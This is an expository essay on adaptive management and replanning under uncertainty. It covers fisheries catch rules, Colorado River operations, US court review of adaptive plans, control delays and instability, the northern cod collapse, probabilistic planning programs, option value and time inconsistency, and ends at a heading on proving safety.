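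However, good evaluations take time. In September 2026, the commission for tuna in the eastern Pacific adopted a long-term strategy for Pacific bluefin, with automatic cuts if the stock declines again. De Augustinis (2026), in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree*, reports that this took ten years of research and mediation. At the same meeting, the members failed to agree on a similar framework for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack.

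### Rules for the Colorado River

Water managers have begun to use similar tests. The US Bureau of Reclamation needed new rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the Colorado River's two largest reservoirs, because the existing ones expire at the end of 2026. It simulated alternative sets of rules across many possible futures, including much drier ones, instead of designing rules for a single forecast of the river's flow.

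On 21 August 2026, the government approved a framework that runs until 2036, but operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028 only. National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* explains that officials will issue new guidelines every two years, within set ranges for reservoir releases and water shortages. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) presents this as flexibility to respond to drought and to any agreement among the states. This flexibility also makes the framework harder to test than a management procedure, because simulating it requires knowing how much water the managers will release in each situation, and a permitted range doesn't determine that.

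The states had failed to agree on their own rules. Under the first guidelines, Arizona, California and Nevada lose 1.25 million acre-feet a year. KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026) notes that the four states upstream face no mandatory federal cuts. Nevada sued on 24 August, claiming among other things that the government had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives, so a court may also review the framework.

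## Adaptive management in practice and in court

Few agencies write out a policy as completely as the tuna commissions did, but many more promise to monitor a project and adjust it as they learn. A reviewer has to decide how much to rely on that promise. Ecologists have looked for evidence that managers keep it, and American judges have had to decide how precise it must be.

### How often managers adapt

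Westgate and colleagues searched a large database of academic journals in October 2011 and then narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation | 1,336 |
| Articles that emphasise it in the title, abstract or keywords | 316 |
| Articles whose authors claim to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
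| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared their results with a conceptual model | 13 |

The abstract describes only the last 13 projects as supported by published monitoring data, although 27 had published some numbers. The 13 include the mallard programme and the Glen Canyon floods.

Fewer than 5% of the articles claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Many of the others were about theory or methods and never claimed to be running a project, so this figure isn't a failure rate. A fairer comparison is between the 13 projects and the 54 that did make the claim, which gives about a quarter.

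Even this figure is based only on published work. The search covered journal articles in English, so it missed agencies' own reports. It also missed any project whose managers used another name for their method. Westgate and colleagues found no fisheries project that claimed to practise adaptive management, though much of the early work was about fisheries, so their search would have missed most of the tested catch rules. But authors rarely publish unfinished studies, so the search probably missed many abandoned projects too.

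A further 58 articles described projects that were still being set up, nearly as many as the 61 about projects under way or complete. Either many projects had started recently or many never get past the planning stage. Westgate and colleagues found some support for the first explanation in the articles' average age of only 4.8 years, though that is also long enough for a project to stall.

*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers to identify obstacles to adaptive wildlife management. It separated obstacles that researchers had observed from those merely repeated from earlier work. Of the observed obstacles, 73% came from the management process, such as unclear goals or too few staff. Laws and institutions accounted for 14%, and the ecosystem for 13%. These figures measure how often papers mention an obstacle,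 which may differ from how much harm it does. Månsson and colleagues also write that only a few projects have led to better management, but they base this on earlier literature, not a new count.

### Why the promise is hard to keep

An agency approves a project once but has to pay for monitoring every year. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, argue that field managers with small budgets have good reason to do the work now and put off the learning until conditions improve. The one person in the agency who cared about a long project may also leave. This explanation is plausible, but Westgate and colleagues found no published case in which authors blamed the demands of monitoring for ending a project. More direct evidence comes from Glen Canyon, where a flood was cancelled in autumn 2025 when a lapse in funding restricted monitoring.

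Experiments also require officials to admit that they don't know what will work, which can embarrass senior staff and politicians. A useful experiment may need a strong contrast between treatments, such as much more frequent burning than usual, which existing rules may forbid. If a species survives in only a few places, managers may not have enough populations to compare treatments. Westgate and colleagues recommend attaching experiments to work that is going ahead anyway. One group of researchers did this at low cost by building a replicated experiment around logging that was already under way.

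Better knowledge doesn't settle conflicts over what people want or give managers the authority to act. The barnacle goose went from threatened to superabundant in three or four decades and is now the most numerous goose in Europe. According to Månsson and colleagues, its legal protection still prevents managers from setting a goal to reduce its numbers, although hunters may shoot geese that are much less common.

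An agency can also use the word "adaptive" to put off a decision. Suppose loggers and conservationists disagree about how much forest a rare bird needs. The agency can approve the logging and promise to adjust if the bird declines, without stating how large a decline would lead it to adjust. Ruhl and Fischman call this the worst use of adaptive management, a pretext for postponing difficult decisions. More research doesn't force a decision either. Scientists had published roughly 2,200 articles on the Florida Everglades by 2012, yet Westgate and colleagues report that turning that research into an adaptive management plan took a huge amount of time and effort.

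### AM-lite

Ruhl and Fischman call the watered-down version of adaptive management "a/m-lite", now usually written AM-lite. AM-lite plans almost never include a hypothesis that the results could disprove, and they often lack any procedure for learning. At the extreme, an agency promises some loosely described response to whatever happens.

Federal regulations encouraged adaptive management. The US Forest Service's 2008 planning rule mentioned it more than twenty times in the preamble but only twice in the rule itself, once to define it and once to declare that planning is adaptive. The rule didn't explain how foresters should do it. Another 2008 rule requires developers who must compensate for damage to wetlands to submit an adaptive management plan, but leaves them to work out the response with a local official of the Army Corps of Engineers when a problem appears. Ruhl and Fischman remark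 that by then a reader could often guess which option an agency favoured by looking for the one with "adaptive" in its name.

A policy, as the term is used here, specifies an action for each observation. AM-lite at best lists some observations, so it is not a policy. A reviewer who approves it has neither a trajectory nor a rule to hold the agency to, which suits the agency.

Ruhl and Fischman accept that a passive approach to adaptive management can suit problems in which actions and outcomes vary little, and they think even a compromised version can work if agencies design it with more discipline. They think agencies are unlikely to practise the full theory without more money and clearer standards from Congress.

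### What judges ask for

Federal judges review many adaptive management plans when somebody sues. They are not ecologists, and US law generally requires them to defer to an agency's expertise. Their job is to decide whether the agency followed the required procedures, gave a reasonable explanation and met the statute's standards.

In May 2010, Ruhl and Fischman found 120 federal decisions containing the phrase "adaptive management". Only 31 applied the law to the adaptive part of a plan, and the government lost more than half of those cases. Their second study, *Judging adaptive management practices of U.S. agencies* (2016), found 53 such opinions, 45% of which overturned the agency. If the second count includes the first and defines losses the same way, the government lost at most about 8 of the 22 later cases, which may mean agencies were learning what courts would accept.

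Plans with adaptive management did about as well in court as others. They lost 45% of the time, and Ruhl and Fischman cite a study of 729 challenges to Forest Service decisions in which the agency won 57.6%. Some of the plans also lost for reasons other than adaptive management. In a dispute over the forests of the Sierra Nevada, an appeals court upheld the adaptive part of the plan but overturned the decision for other failings in the environmental review.

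The 2016 study identified three recurring defects in the plans that courts criticised: agencies had no clear objectives or monitoring protocol, set no thresholds, or did not state what they would do when a threshold was crossed. An invented plan for sheep grazing in a mountain meadow shows what is missing:

| What the reviewer needs to know | AM-lite | A plan that a judge can check |
|---|---|---|
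| The objective, and how managers will measure it | Healthy meadows, with periodic inspections | Average grass height of at least 10 cm, measured at 20 fixed plots every August |
| The threshold for a change | Signs of decline | An average below 10 cm in any year |
| The action that must follow | Appropriate adjustments | 30% fewer sheep the next summer |

In a real case about sheep grazing, the court rejected the agency's first adaptive plan. The second plan included numerical criteria and was upheld. A judge can check whether such criteria exist without knowing how many sheep a meadow can support, but that check doesn't show whether the criteria would protect the meadow. If grass needs to be 15 cm tall to recover, the plan in the right-hand column would pass all three tests and still ruin the meadow. Discovering this would require testing the rule itself, as fisheries scientists do with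 simulations.

Thresholds are not enough unless crossing one requires action. The pumps that move water from the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta to farms and cities can kill the delta smelt, a small protected fish. In 2005, the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that operating the federal Central Valley Project and California's State Water Project would not jeopardise the species. It relied partly on an adaptive process with numerical triggers. If conditions crossed a trigger, biologists had to meet and recommend a response, but the water managers could decline to follow it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), a federal judge found the process inadequate because it did not require any action to protect the fish.

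In 2007, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service removed the grizzly bears around Yellowstone from the list of threatened species, while beetles and disease were killing the whitebark pines whose seeds the bears eat. The Service argued, among other things, that monitoring and adaptive management would deal with any problems that arose. In *Greater Yellowstone Coalition v. Servheen* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Service had not adequately explained why the loss of the pines would not threaten the bears. The judges added that an agency cannot answer scientific uncertainty merely by invoking adaptive management.

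That seems right even for a better plan than the Service's. Managers can count bears every year, but they can't quickly replace a forest of slow-growing trees, so a falling bear count might be a precise trigger and still come too late. Ruhl and Fischman similarly conclude from the earlier cases that no adaptive procedure, however well designed, replaces the agency's duty to show that its plan will meet the legal standard.

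They also found that large plans tend to do better in court than small ones. Four large programmes accounted for about half of the litigation, including one covering 24.4 million acres of forest in Washington and Oregon. A large area gives managers room to protect one place while they experiment in another, and to leave some land untouched for comparison. Larger budgets may also help explain the difference.

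Judges have mostly been sympathetic to the idea of adaptive management. One came close to requiring it, holding that certain plans for protected species must include some way to respond to unforeseen circumstances. But an agency can win in court without managing well. No law generally requires agencies to run experiments or test hypotheses, so judges can approve an adaptive plan even if nobody will learn anything from it.

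### Flexibility and finality

Under US administrative law, an agency is expected to consult the public, make a decision and then defend it. Ruhl and Fischman compare this to flipping a switch, and adaptive management to continually turning a dial. Courts are better equipped to review a single decision than a series of adjustments, because they can usually hear a challenge only to a *final* action, one that completes the agency's deliberation and has legal consequences.

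Suppose an agency approves a ten-year grazing plan and allows 10% more sheep in the third year. If that adjustment is a final action, anyone affected can challenge it, and the agency may face a lawsuit each time it changes the plan in response to what it has learned. If it isn't final, the public's only chance to object may have been when the plan was approved, before anyone knew about the increase. Agencies can't always avoid review by calling a decision provisional. Craig and Ruhl (2014) note in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* that the Supreme Court has treated actions an agency considered tentative as final when they had legal consequences.

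An agency's failure to adjust its management can be hard to challenge in court. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. Statements in a land-use plan about future monitoring ordinarily don't create such a duty, so the public may be unable to enforce them unless the agency has made a clear and binding commitment.

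This makes the three tests more important. If the original plan specifies how many sheep may graze at each grass height, people can contest the rule before it takes effect and later check whether managers measured the grass properly and followed the rule. If the plan says only that managers will make appropriate adjustments, people have little to contest at the start or enforce afterwards.

Craig and Ruhl propose a separate legal track for adaptive management. The public would take part fully when the agency sets goals and chooses its measures. The agency could then make adjustments without a new consultation or lawsuit each time, but would have to publish them and its monitoring results regularly. At set intervals, the agency would return to setting goals and choosing measures, and the public could contest the goals again with several years of data.

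Craig and Ruhl admit that continual public debate and a steady programme of adaptive management are in tension. Under their proposal, the balance depends on how long the public must wait between chances to challenge the programme. Short intervals would bring back constant litigation, while long ones would leave the public with reports it can read but not act on.

Congress already allows the Federal Reserve's Open Market Committee to manage adaptively. The committee adjusts its target for interest rates as the economy changes. It is largely exempt from ordinary administrative procedures, and courts have refused to review its decisions. The example shows that the law can accommodate constant adjustment, but that much outside review may be lost.

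Critics led by the legal scholar Holly Doremus have objected that agencies use adaptive management to justify actions they would otherwise have to refuse, such as issuing permits that allow some harm to endangered species. Craig and Ruhl reply that a well-designed adaptive plan should make approval more likely if uncertainty is high, managers can control the outcome and the risk of irreversible damage is low. The dispute is therefore largely about who has to show that these conditions hold. Craig and Ruhl themselves think most agency decisions don't meet them.

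### Changes in US law since 2025

Many challenges to adaptive plans rely on the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the impact assessments that Holling criticised. On 29 May 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win. According to the legal reporting service ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices held 8–0 that a lower court had failed to give the agency the substantial deference the Act requires. They also held that the agency did not have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate in time and place from the railway.

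According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the ruling also means that a court does not always have to suspend a project's approval when it finds a fault in the assessment and sends it back.

Judges may now find it harder to reject an environmental assessment for having vague triggers, although the case was not about adaptive management. An agency that loses may also be able to continue the project while it rewrites the plan. The delta smelt and grizzly decisions are less exposed to the ruling because they rested on the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to meet standards for protecting species as well as follow a procedure.

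The Council on Environmental Quality, part of the White House, has also withdrawn the national regulations governing how agencies carry out environmental reviews. Its interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), took effect on 11 April 2025, and it adopted a final rule under the same title on 8 January 2026 (Council on Environmental Quality 2026). The Act itself remains in force. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the council concluded it had no authority to bind other agencies, and that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework.

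In September 2025, the council also issued guidance that agencies need consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. The guidance isn't binding. Its passage on effects separate in time or place concerns other projects, so it doesn't clearly settle how agencies should assess later adjustments to the same project.

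The Interior Department's 2008 procedures called on its agencies to use adaptive management but didn't specify what an adaptive plan must contain. The department wrote those procedures to supplement national regulations that no longer exist, according to a department notice republished by IHMM, an institute for hazardous-materials managers. Each agency now relies on its own procedures, so the detail that reviewers can demand in an adaptive plan may depend more on which agency wrote the plan.

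## Where replanning fails

A planner who monitors carefully and is willing to change course can still fail. The correction may come too late, rely on a false reading, or follow damage that nobody can undo. Sometimes replanning fails because other people take advantage of the planner's freedom to change course.

### Corrections that arrive late

In the example of a gap that grows by 20% a step, the best policy keeps the variance at 1 as long as the planner knows the current gap. Now suppose that each measurement arrives d steps late. The planner can estimate the current gap from the old measurement and its own actions since then. But it doesn't know about the shocks of the last d steps, which have been growing in the meantime. The smallest variance it can achieve is

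1 + 1.44 + … + 1.44ᵈ = (1.44ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / 0.44

The same calculation works for other growth rates:

| Change in the gap per step, if nobody acts | No delay | 5 steps late | 10 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 20% | 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Grows by 5% | 1 | 7.8 | 19 |
| Grows by 20% | 1 | 18 | 123 |
| Grows by 50% | 1 | 103 | 5,985 |

Even a very long delay does limited harm if the gap shrinks by itself, because old shocks fade, but the harm has no upper limit if the gap grows.

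These are the best results a planner can get when it allows for the delay. If it instead applies the old rule of −1.2x to a reading just one step old, it keeps correcting for a gap that has since changed. It overshoots in both directions, and the swings grow by almost 10% with each step.

Stein (2003) explains a more general limit on controlling unstable systems in terms of *sensitivity*, the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Feedback reduces the effect when sensitivity is below 1 and amplifies it when sensitivity is above 1. Sensitivity depends on how fast the disturbance varies, so a controller may suppress slow disturbances while amplifying fast ones.

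The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that no controller can change the total of the logarithm of sensitivity over all frequencies. A controller that lowers sensitivity at some frequencies must therefore raise it at others. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. The total is zero for a stable system and πp for a system with a single unstable motion that grows in proportion to e^(pt).

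With infinitely fast equipment, the designer could spread the dirt so thinly over the high frequencies that it hardly mattered. Real sensors, computers and motors respond reliably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the *available bandwidth*, Ω. If sensitivity is the same everywhere below that frequency, its smallest possible value is

e^(πp/Ω)

This explains why a long stick is easier to balance on your hand than a short one. A stick of length L falls at a rate of p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second, or about two cycles per second. At 12 radians per second, the minimum sensitivity is about 2.4 for a three-foot stick, 4.4 for a one-foot stick and 8.2 for a six-inch stick. At such high values, a small mistake is enough to lose control.

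In some flight conditions the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was as unstable as a one-foot stick balanced upright, and a deviation could double in about 0.12 seconds. Its structure and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second, less than seven times its rate of divergence. Stein recommends at least ten times. Several teams used advanced design software and noticed only late that no controller could meet the usual safety margins. The aircraft flew under relaxed requirements and completed 374 test flights without incident, so Stein's rule of thumb leaves some room for error.

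Stein's other case is the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power. On the night of the 1986 accident, the automatic controller held power steady at 200 megawatts, well below the permitted minimum of 700. It had done this by withdrawing nearly all the control rods, leaving six to eight in the core when the regulations required 30. The power reading looked steady while the reactor was losing its capacity to respond. When power began to rise, the controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but they moved too slowly. Stein relied on an early account. A 1992 review for the International Atomic Energy Agency put more weight on the rods' design, which could briefly increase the reaction as they entered the core.

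Operators had also switched off automatic shutdown circuits. According to Stein, these could still have saved the plant late in the sequence. A trigger therefore has to act early enough, and people must not be able to disable it casually.

### Setting the trigger early

If planners know how long a response takes, they can allow for the delay by starting at least that long before the danger arrives. Suppose a sea wall can cope with another 60 cm of sea-level rise, the sea is rising by 1 cm a year and a new wall takes 20 years to build. Officials must start work once the sea has risen 40 cm. If it rises by 2 cm a year, they must start at 20 cm. If they also check only every five years, the sea can rise another 10 cm between checks, so they must lower the trigger for starting work to 10 cm.

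London's flood planners use this approach. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan published in 2012 contains several possible *pathways*, or sequences of flood defences, and a framework for switching between them as climate projections change. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* charts one such pathway, from raising existing walls to building a new barrage. The chart marks decision points and their lead times, so it shows both when officials must decide and when the new defence must be ready.

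According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials review indicators such as population and the condition of the defences every five years, and update the plan every ten. The first full update brought forward two of the most important deadlines. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier must now be adapted by 2050, 15 years earlier than before, and the decision on how to replace the barrier must be made by 2040 instead of 2050.

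The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* says that upgrading the defences will take significantly longer than officials had thought, and that some need raising sooner. Officials found this through scheduled reviews with decades to spare, which is good evidence that such reviews work, but not that the original triggers were accurate. The agency also has limited power to speed up the work because it owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, according to the chair of the plan's advisory group in an agency press release.

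### A misread state

Random measurement errors tend to cancel out over time, but a constant error does not. Suppose the planner in the 20% example has an instrument that always reads 10 below the true gap. If it applies −1.2 times the reading, the gap settles at around 12 while the instrument shows about 2. The planner seems to be doing well, and replanning more often won't reveal the error.

Something similar happened with the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. In the mid-1980s, Canadian scientists recommended a catch limit based on a rule that looked cautious. The rule set fishing at the level where a small increase would add only a tenth as much catch as the same increase in an unfished stock. This meant catching roughly a sixth of the fully grown fish each year.

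The rule needed an estimate of how many fish there were. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, describes how government scientists got the estimate wrong. The scientists had two sources of data, the catch rates of commercial boats and research surveys. The surveys always gave the lower estimate. The scientists usually chose a figure about halfway between the two because they had no good reason to give either source more weight.

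Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but Baird and colleagues attribute part of the increase to fleets becoming more efficient. Boats can also maintain their catch rates by finding where fish are still dense. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that between 1981 and 1992 the share of survey tows that found few fish rose from 76% to 97%, while the share with medium catches fell from 22% to 2%. But about 1.5% of tows kept finding dense shoals until 1992, so a captain who knew where those shoals were might hardly have noticed the decline.

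Then the 1986 survey found far more cod than the two before it. The scientists had plausible reasons to think the earlier surveys were too low. The water had been unusually cold, and the surveys had found fewer flatfish even though few boats were catching them. The scientists accepted the high figure, and in 1987 they estimated the stock of cod aged four or older at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990, they had concluded the true figure was only about 60% of that. A rule meant to take a sixth of the stock will take more than a quarter if the estimate is that far off.

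By early 1989 the scientists had largely corrected the error, and the rule implied a 1989 catch of 125,000 t. The government set the limit at 235,000 t, which the scientists expected to keep the stock roughly steady until the start of 1990. The error therefore explains the earlier limits much better than it explains this one.

Canada closed the northern cod fishery in 1992. Scientists disagree about how much the use of commercial catch rates to estimate stock size contributed to the collapse. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, warn that optimistic assessments can lead to excessive catch limits and that optimistic long-term forecasts can lead to too many boats. But *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* compares estimates made with and without the catch rates. Including them inflated the estimates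 in some years, but the paper found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Offshore survey estimates also kept declining after the closure, so fishing may not be the whole explanation.

The usual remedy is to measure the state in several independent ways, as the managers of southern bluefin tuna now do. This helps only if managers treat a lasting disagreement between the measurements as a warning. The cod scientists had two measurements that disagreed every year, and averaging them hid the problem. A rule could instead require smaller catches until somebody explains the difference. Such a rule would sometimes reduce catches unnecessarily, since later analysis confirmed that the 1984 and 1985 surveys had been too low.

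### Dead ends

Replanning can work surprisingly well even when the planner ignores chance. In 2004, researchers held the first international competition for *probabilistic planning*, in which a program must reach a goal through actions with uncertain results. The organisers' computer simulated the world and reported the new state after each action. Each program had 15 minutes to attempt each problem up to 30 times.

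The winner, FF-Replan, was one of the simplest entries. It assumed every action would have its most likely result and passed the simplified problem to FF, an existing planner for predictable worlds (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007). It followed FF's plan until something unexpected happened, then ran FF again from the new state.

FF-Replan did best where mistakes were easy to repair. In one set of problems, a robot hand stacks blocks and sometimes drops one on the table. The program then replans and picks the block up again. But both the winning version and a later one failed most of their attempts at problems with dead ends, which are states from which the goal can't be reached. In one such problem, a block may explode when the hand puts it down.

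Whether the planner can recover from a mistake matters more than how likely the mistake is. Suppose a job takes 100 actions and each has a 1% chance of going wrong. If one extra action repairs a mistake, the job takes about 101 actions on average. If mistakes can't be repaired, the planner has a 37% chance of finishing.

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to define the problems where replanning of this kind falls short. treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises their conditions. The problem must have more than one route to the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which one it takes. The planner must also be able to lower the risk of reaching a dead end by choosing one action over another, where both actions leave some chance of success. If every route is equally dangerous, a planner that considers the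 probabilities has no advantage over one that replans.

Thiébaux and Little also wrote a short test problem called "climber". You are on a roof and your ladder has fallen. You can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back, or you can climb down without it and risk a 40% chance of a fatal fall. FF-Replan assumes the most likely result, so it treats the climb as safe. It chooses to climb because that takes one action, while calling for help and then using the ladder takes two. If the fall is fatal, it cannot replan.

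The later version of FF-Replan treats every possible result of an action as something the planner may choose. It also climbs, because it can choose the result in which it doesn't fall. A third method penalizes plans that rely on unlikely results, and it calls for help. But it judges each plan only by its most likely course of events. Suppose one action can succeed in ten ways, each with a probability of 9%, and another can succeed in only one way, with a probability of 50%. The third method chooses the second action, although the first succeeds 90% of the time.

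These failures come from ignoring the probabilities, not from replanning itself. But the programs that considered probabilities didn't always do better. Yoon and colleagues report that every other entrant in 2004 failed completely on the exploding blocks, while the later version of FF-Replan, tested afterwards, had a few successes. It also outperformed the official entrants in the 2006 competition overall, partly because it could handle larger problems and partly because many of the dead ends that year were easy to avoid.

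### The value of keeping an option open

If the designers know which states are dead ends, they can forbid any plan that leads to one, as with the terminal constraint that made the car brake in time. Often they don't know, or they disagree about whether the loss would matter. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area or preserve it.

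A hypothetical example illustrates the argument. Developing a valley is worth 10 in each of two decades. Preserving it is worth 8 in the first decade and either 2 or 18 in the second, with equal probability. Everyone will know which of the two values is right by the end of the first decade.

A planner that uses only the averages expects 20 from developing now and 18 from preserving the valley throughout, so it develops. Even if it reconsiders after ten years, the valley can no longer be preserved. If it waits instead, it can develop the valley in the second decade if preservation turns out to be worth 2, and keep it if preservation is worth 18. Waiting gives 8 in the first decade and an average of 14 in the second, or 22 in total.

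The difference between 22 and 18 is the value of being able to use the new information, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses plain averages. Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to wait, either. If people could restore the valley at no cost, developing it now would be worth 24 on average, and the planner should go ahead.

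The Environment Agency has followed similar reasoning by keeping every option for replacing the Thames Barrier open until 2040. The deadline reflects a limit of that reasoning, because if London waits too long, it will no longer have time to build some of the defences.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, turned this concern into practical advice in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. He therefore recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly and cheaply.

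A city that needs more electricity might build several small power stations one at a time instead of one large one, even if each unit of power costs more, so that it can stop after the third if demand falls. This approach seems most useful when forecasts are poor, but it doesn't determine how much extra the city should pay. If demand grows as expected, the city will have paid for flexibility it never used.

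### When others expect the planner to replan

Unlike the fish, rivers and machines discussed so far, people anticipate what the planner will do next. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that, because of this, making the best decision at each step can produce a poor policy overall, even if the planner makes no forecasting errors.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is cheaper than letting them flood, so a government that is free to reconsider will build the defences. People expect this, so they build the houses despite the announcement.

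Suppose 100 households would each gain 2 by living beside the river. Expected flood damage is 8 per house, and a levee that prevents all of it costs 500:

| | Gain to households | Damage or levee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No houses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Houses and a levee | 200 | −500 | −300 |
| Houses without a levee | 200 | −800 | −600 |

Once the houses are built, the government prefers a loss of 500 to a loss of 800, so it builds the levee at public expense. If people had believed it would never build the levee, each household would have faced a loss of 6 and stayed away. The government ends up 300 worse off because it makes the best choice available at the time.

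This works only if enough people build. The government will protect 63 houses but not 62, because it takes 63 for the expected damage, 504, to exceed the price of the levee. A household therefore has to expect many others to build too.

Kydland and Prescott give a general reason for the problem. The policy people expect in the second year can affect how they behave in the first, so a planner choosing the second-year policy in advance should take that effect into account. A planner who chooses again in the second year ignores it, because the first-year behaviour has already happened. Replanning is harmless if the expected policy doesn't influence earlier behaviour, or if that influence doesn't change the outcome. Otherwise the planner will generally want to abandon the plan that was best at the start, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*. The same problem affects patents. The promise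 of a patent encourages an inventor to create something, but once the invention exists, the government may want to let everyone use it.

The remedy is to remove some of the planner's freedom. A law against building on the flood plain would work, as would a credible commitment never to protect the houses. Publishing a policy is not enough if the policy encourages building. If the planner promises a levee once there are 63 houses, builders have a good reason to build 63.

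Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to follow simple economic rules that are difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules might take effect only after a two-year delay. The delay needn't apply to responses that an existing rule prescribes, so a fishery could still reduce its catch as soon as a survey found fewer fish. But if the rule itself is wrong, people would have to follow it for two more years after discovering the mistake, unless they could persuade everyone that it was an emergency.

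## Why a policy is harder to check than a trajectory

Kydland and Prescott recommended committing to rules that are difficult to change. Before anyone commits to such a rule, a reviewer has to find out what it will do, which is usually harder than reading a list of steps.

Suppose a planner takes 12 actions and receives one of three possible observations before each. A trajectory is a list of 12 actions, and a reviewer can check whether each one is legal, affordable and reversible. A policy that remembers all its observations can respond differently to each of the 3¹², or 531,441, possible sequences of 12 observations. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take more than four years of full-time work.

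Most of this growth comes from the policy's memory of earlier observations. If the policy used only the latest observation, three lines would describe it completely, but the reviewer would still have to work out what following them would do over 12 steps.

A fixed list of actions is also hard to check if the world is unpredictable. With three possible outcomes at each step, the same 12 actions can also lead to 531,441 different histories. The reviewer knows what the planner will do in all of them, but not whether the actions will work.

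### Writing the policy down

In *Universal Planning* (1989), the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg argued against giving a robot a *universal plan*, a table with an action for every situation it could meet. A robot with n sensors, each either on or off, can face 2ⁿ situations. Even if each entry is only "act" or "don't act", there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables. There are far fewer small electronic circuits, so most tables require a large circuit. By Ginsberg's formula, a typical table needs at least about 60 logic gates for 10 sensors, 31,000 for 20 and 20 million for 30.

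Ginsberg's argument is about the space needed to write a plan out in full, not how hard the plan is to find or check. It also applies to a typical table, and useful policies may be far from typical. For example, the rule u = −1.2x fits on one line and covers infinitely many states. According to *Towards Efficient Universal* (2000), the main defence offered by Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term "universal plan", was that real planning problems have structure.

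One of Ginsberg's examples was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 possible situations. *Penguins Can Make Cake*, a reply to Ginsberg, presented Blockhead, a program that solves this problem efficiently.

Ginsberg accepted planning for likely contingencies, but he wanted the robot to work out its response to others as they arose, as a receding-horizon controller does. This keeps the written policy short, but a reviewer has to run the calculation to find out what the controller will do in a given situation.

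### Working out whether a plan succeeds

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) studies the problem of deciding whether a given plan's chance of reaching the goal is above a stated threshold, when the probabilities of each action's results are known.

They illustrate it with the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Each attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't.

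| Plan | Form | Chance of a castle |
|---|---|---|
| Dig, dig, build | Fixed sequence | 43.75% |
| Dig until there is a moat, at most three times, then build | Branching | 46.875% |
| Keep going until the castle stands | Looping | 100% eventually |

With four possible states, anyone can check these figures by hand. The calculation becomes hard when a short description covers a huge number of states, as when 30 yes-or-no facts define more than a billion. For such compact descriptions, Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a fixed sequence or a branching plan without loops is PP-complete, which is roughly as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for most settings of its variables. Evaluating a looping plan is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe, but have not proved, is harder. If the description lists every state separately, all three problems are easy relative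 to the length of the list.

The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that a branching plan is always harder to evaluate than a fixed one. But it covers only plans about as short as the description of the world, and a table of half a million histories would usually be much longer. It also concerns the worst case, so many plans will be easier to evaluate. The advantage of a trajectory is that the reviewer knows its actions in advance, but its chance of success may be just as hard to calculate as a branching plan's.

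### Proving that the system stays safe

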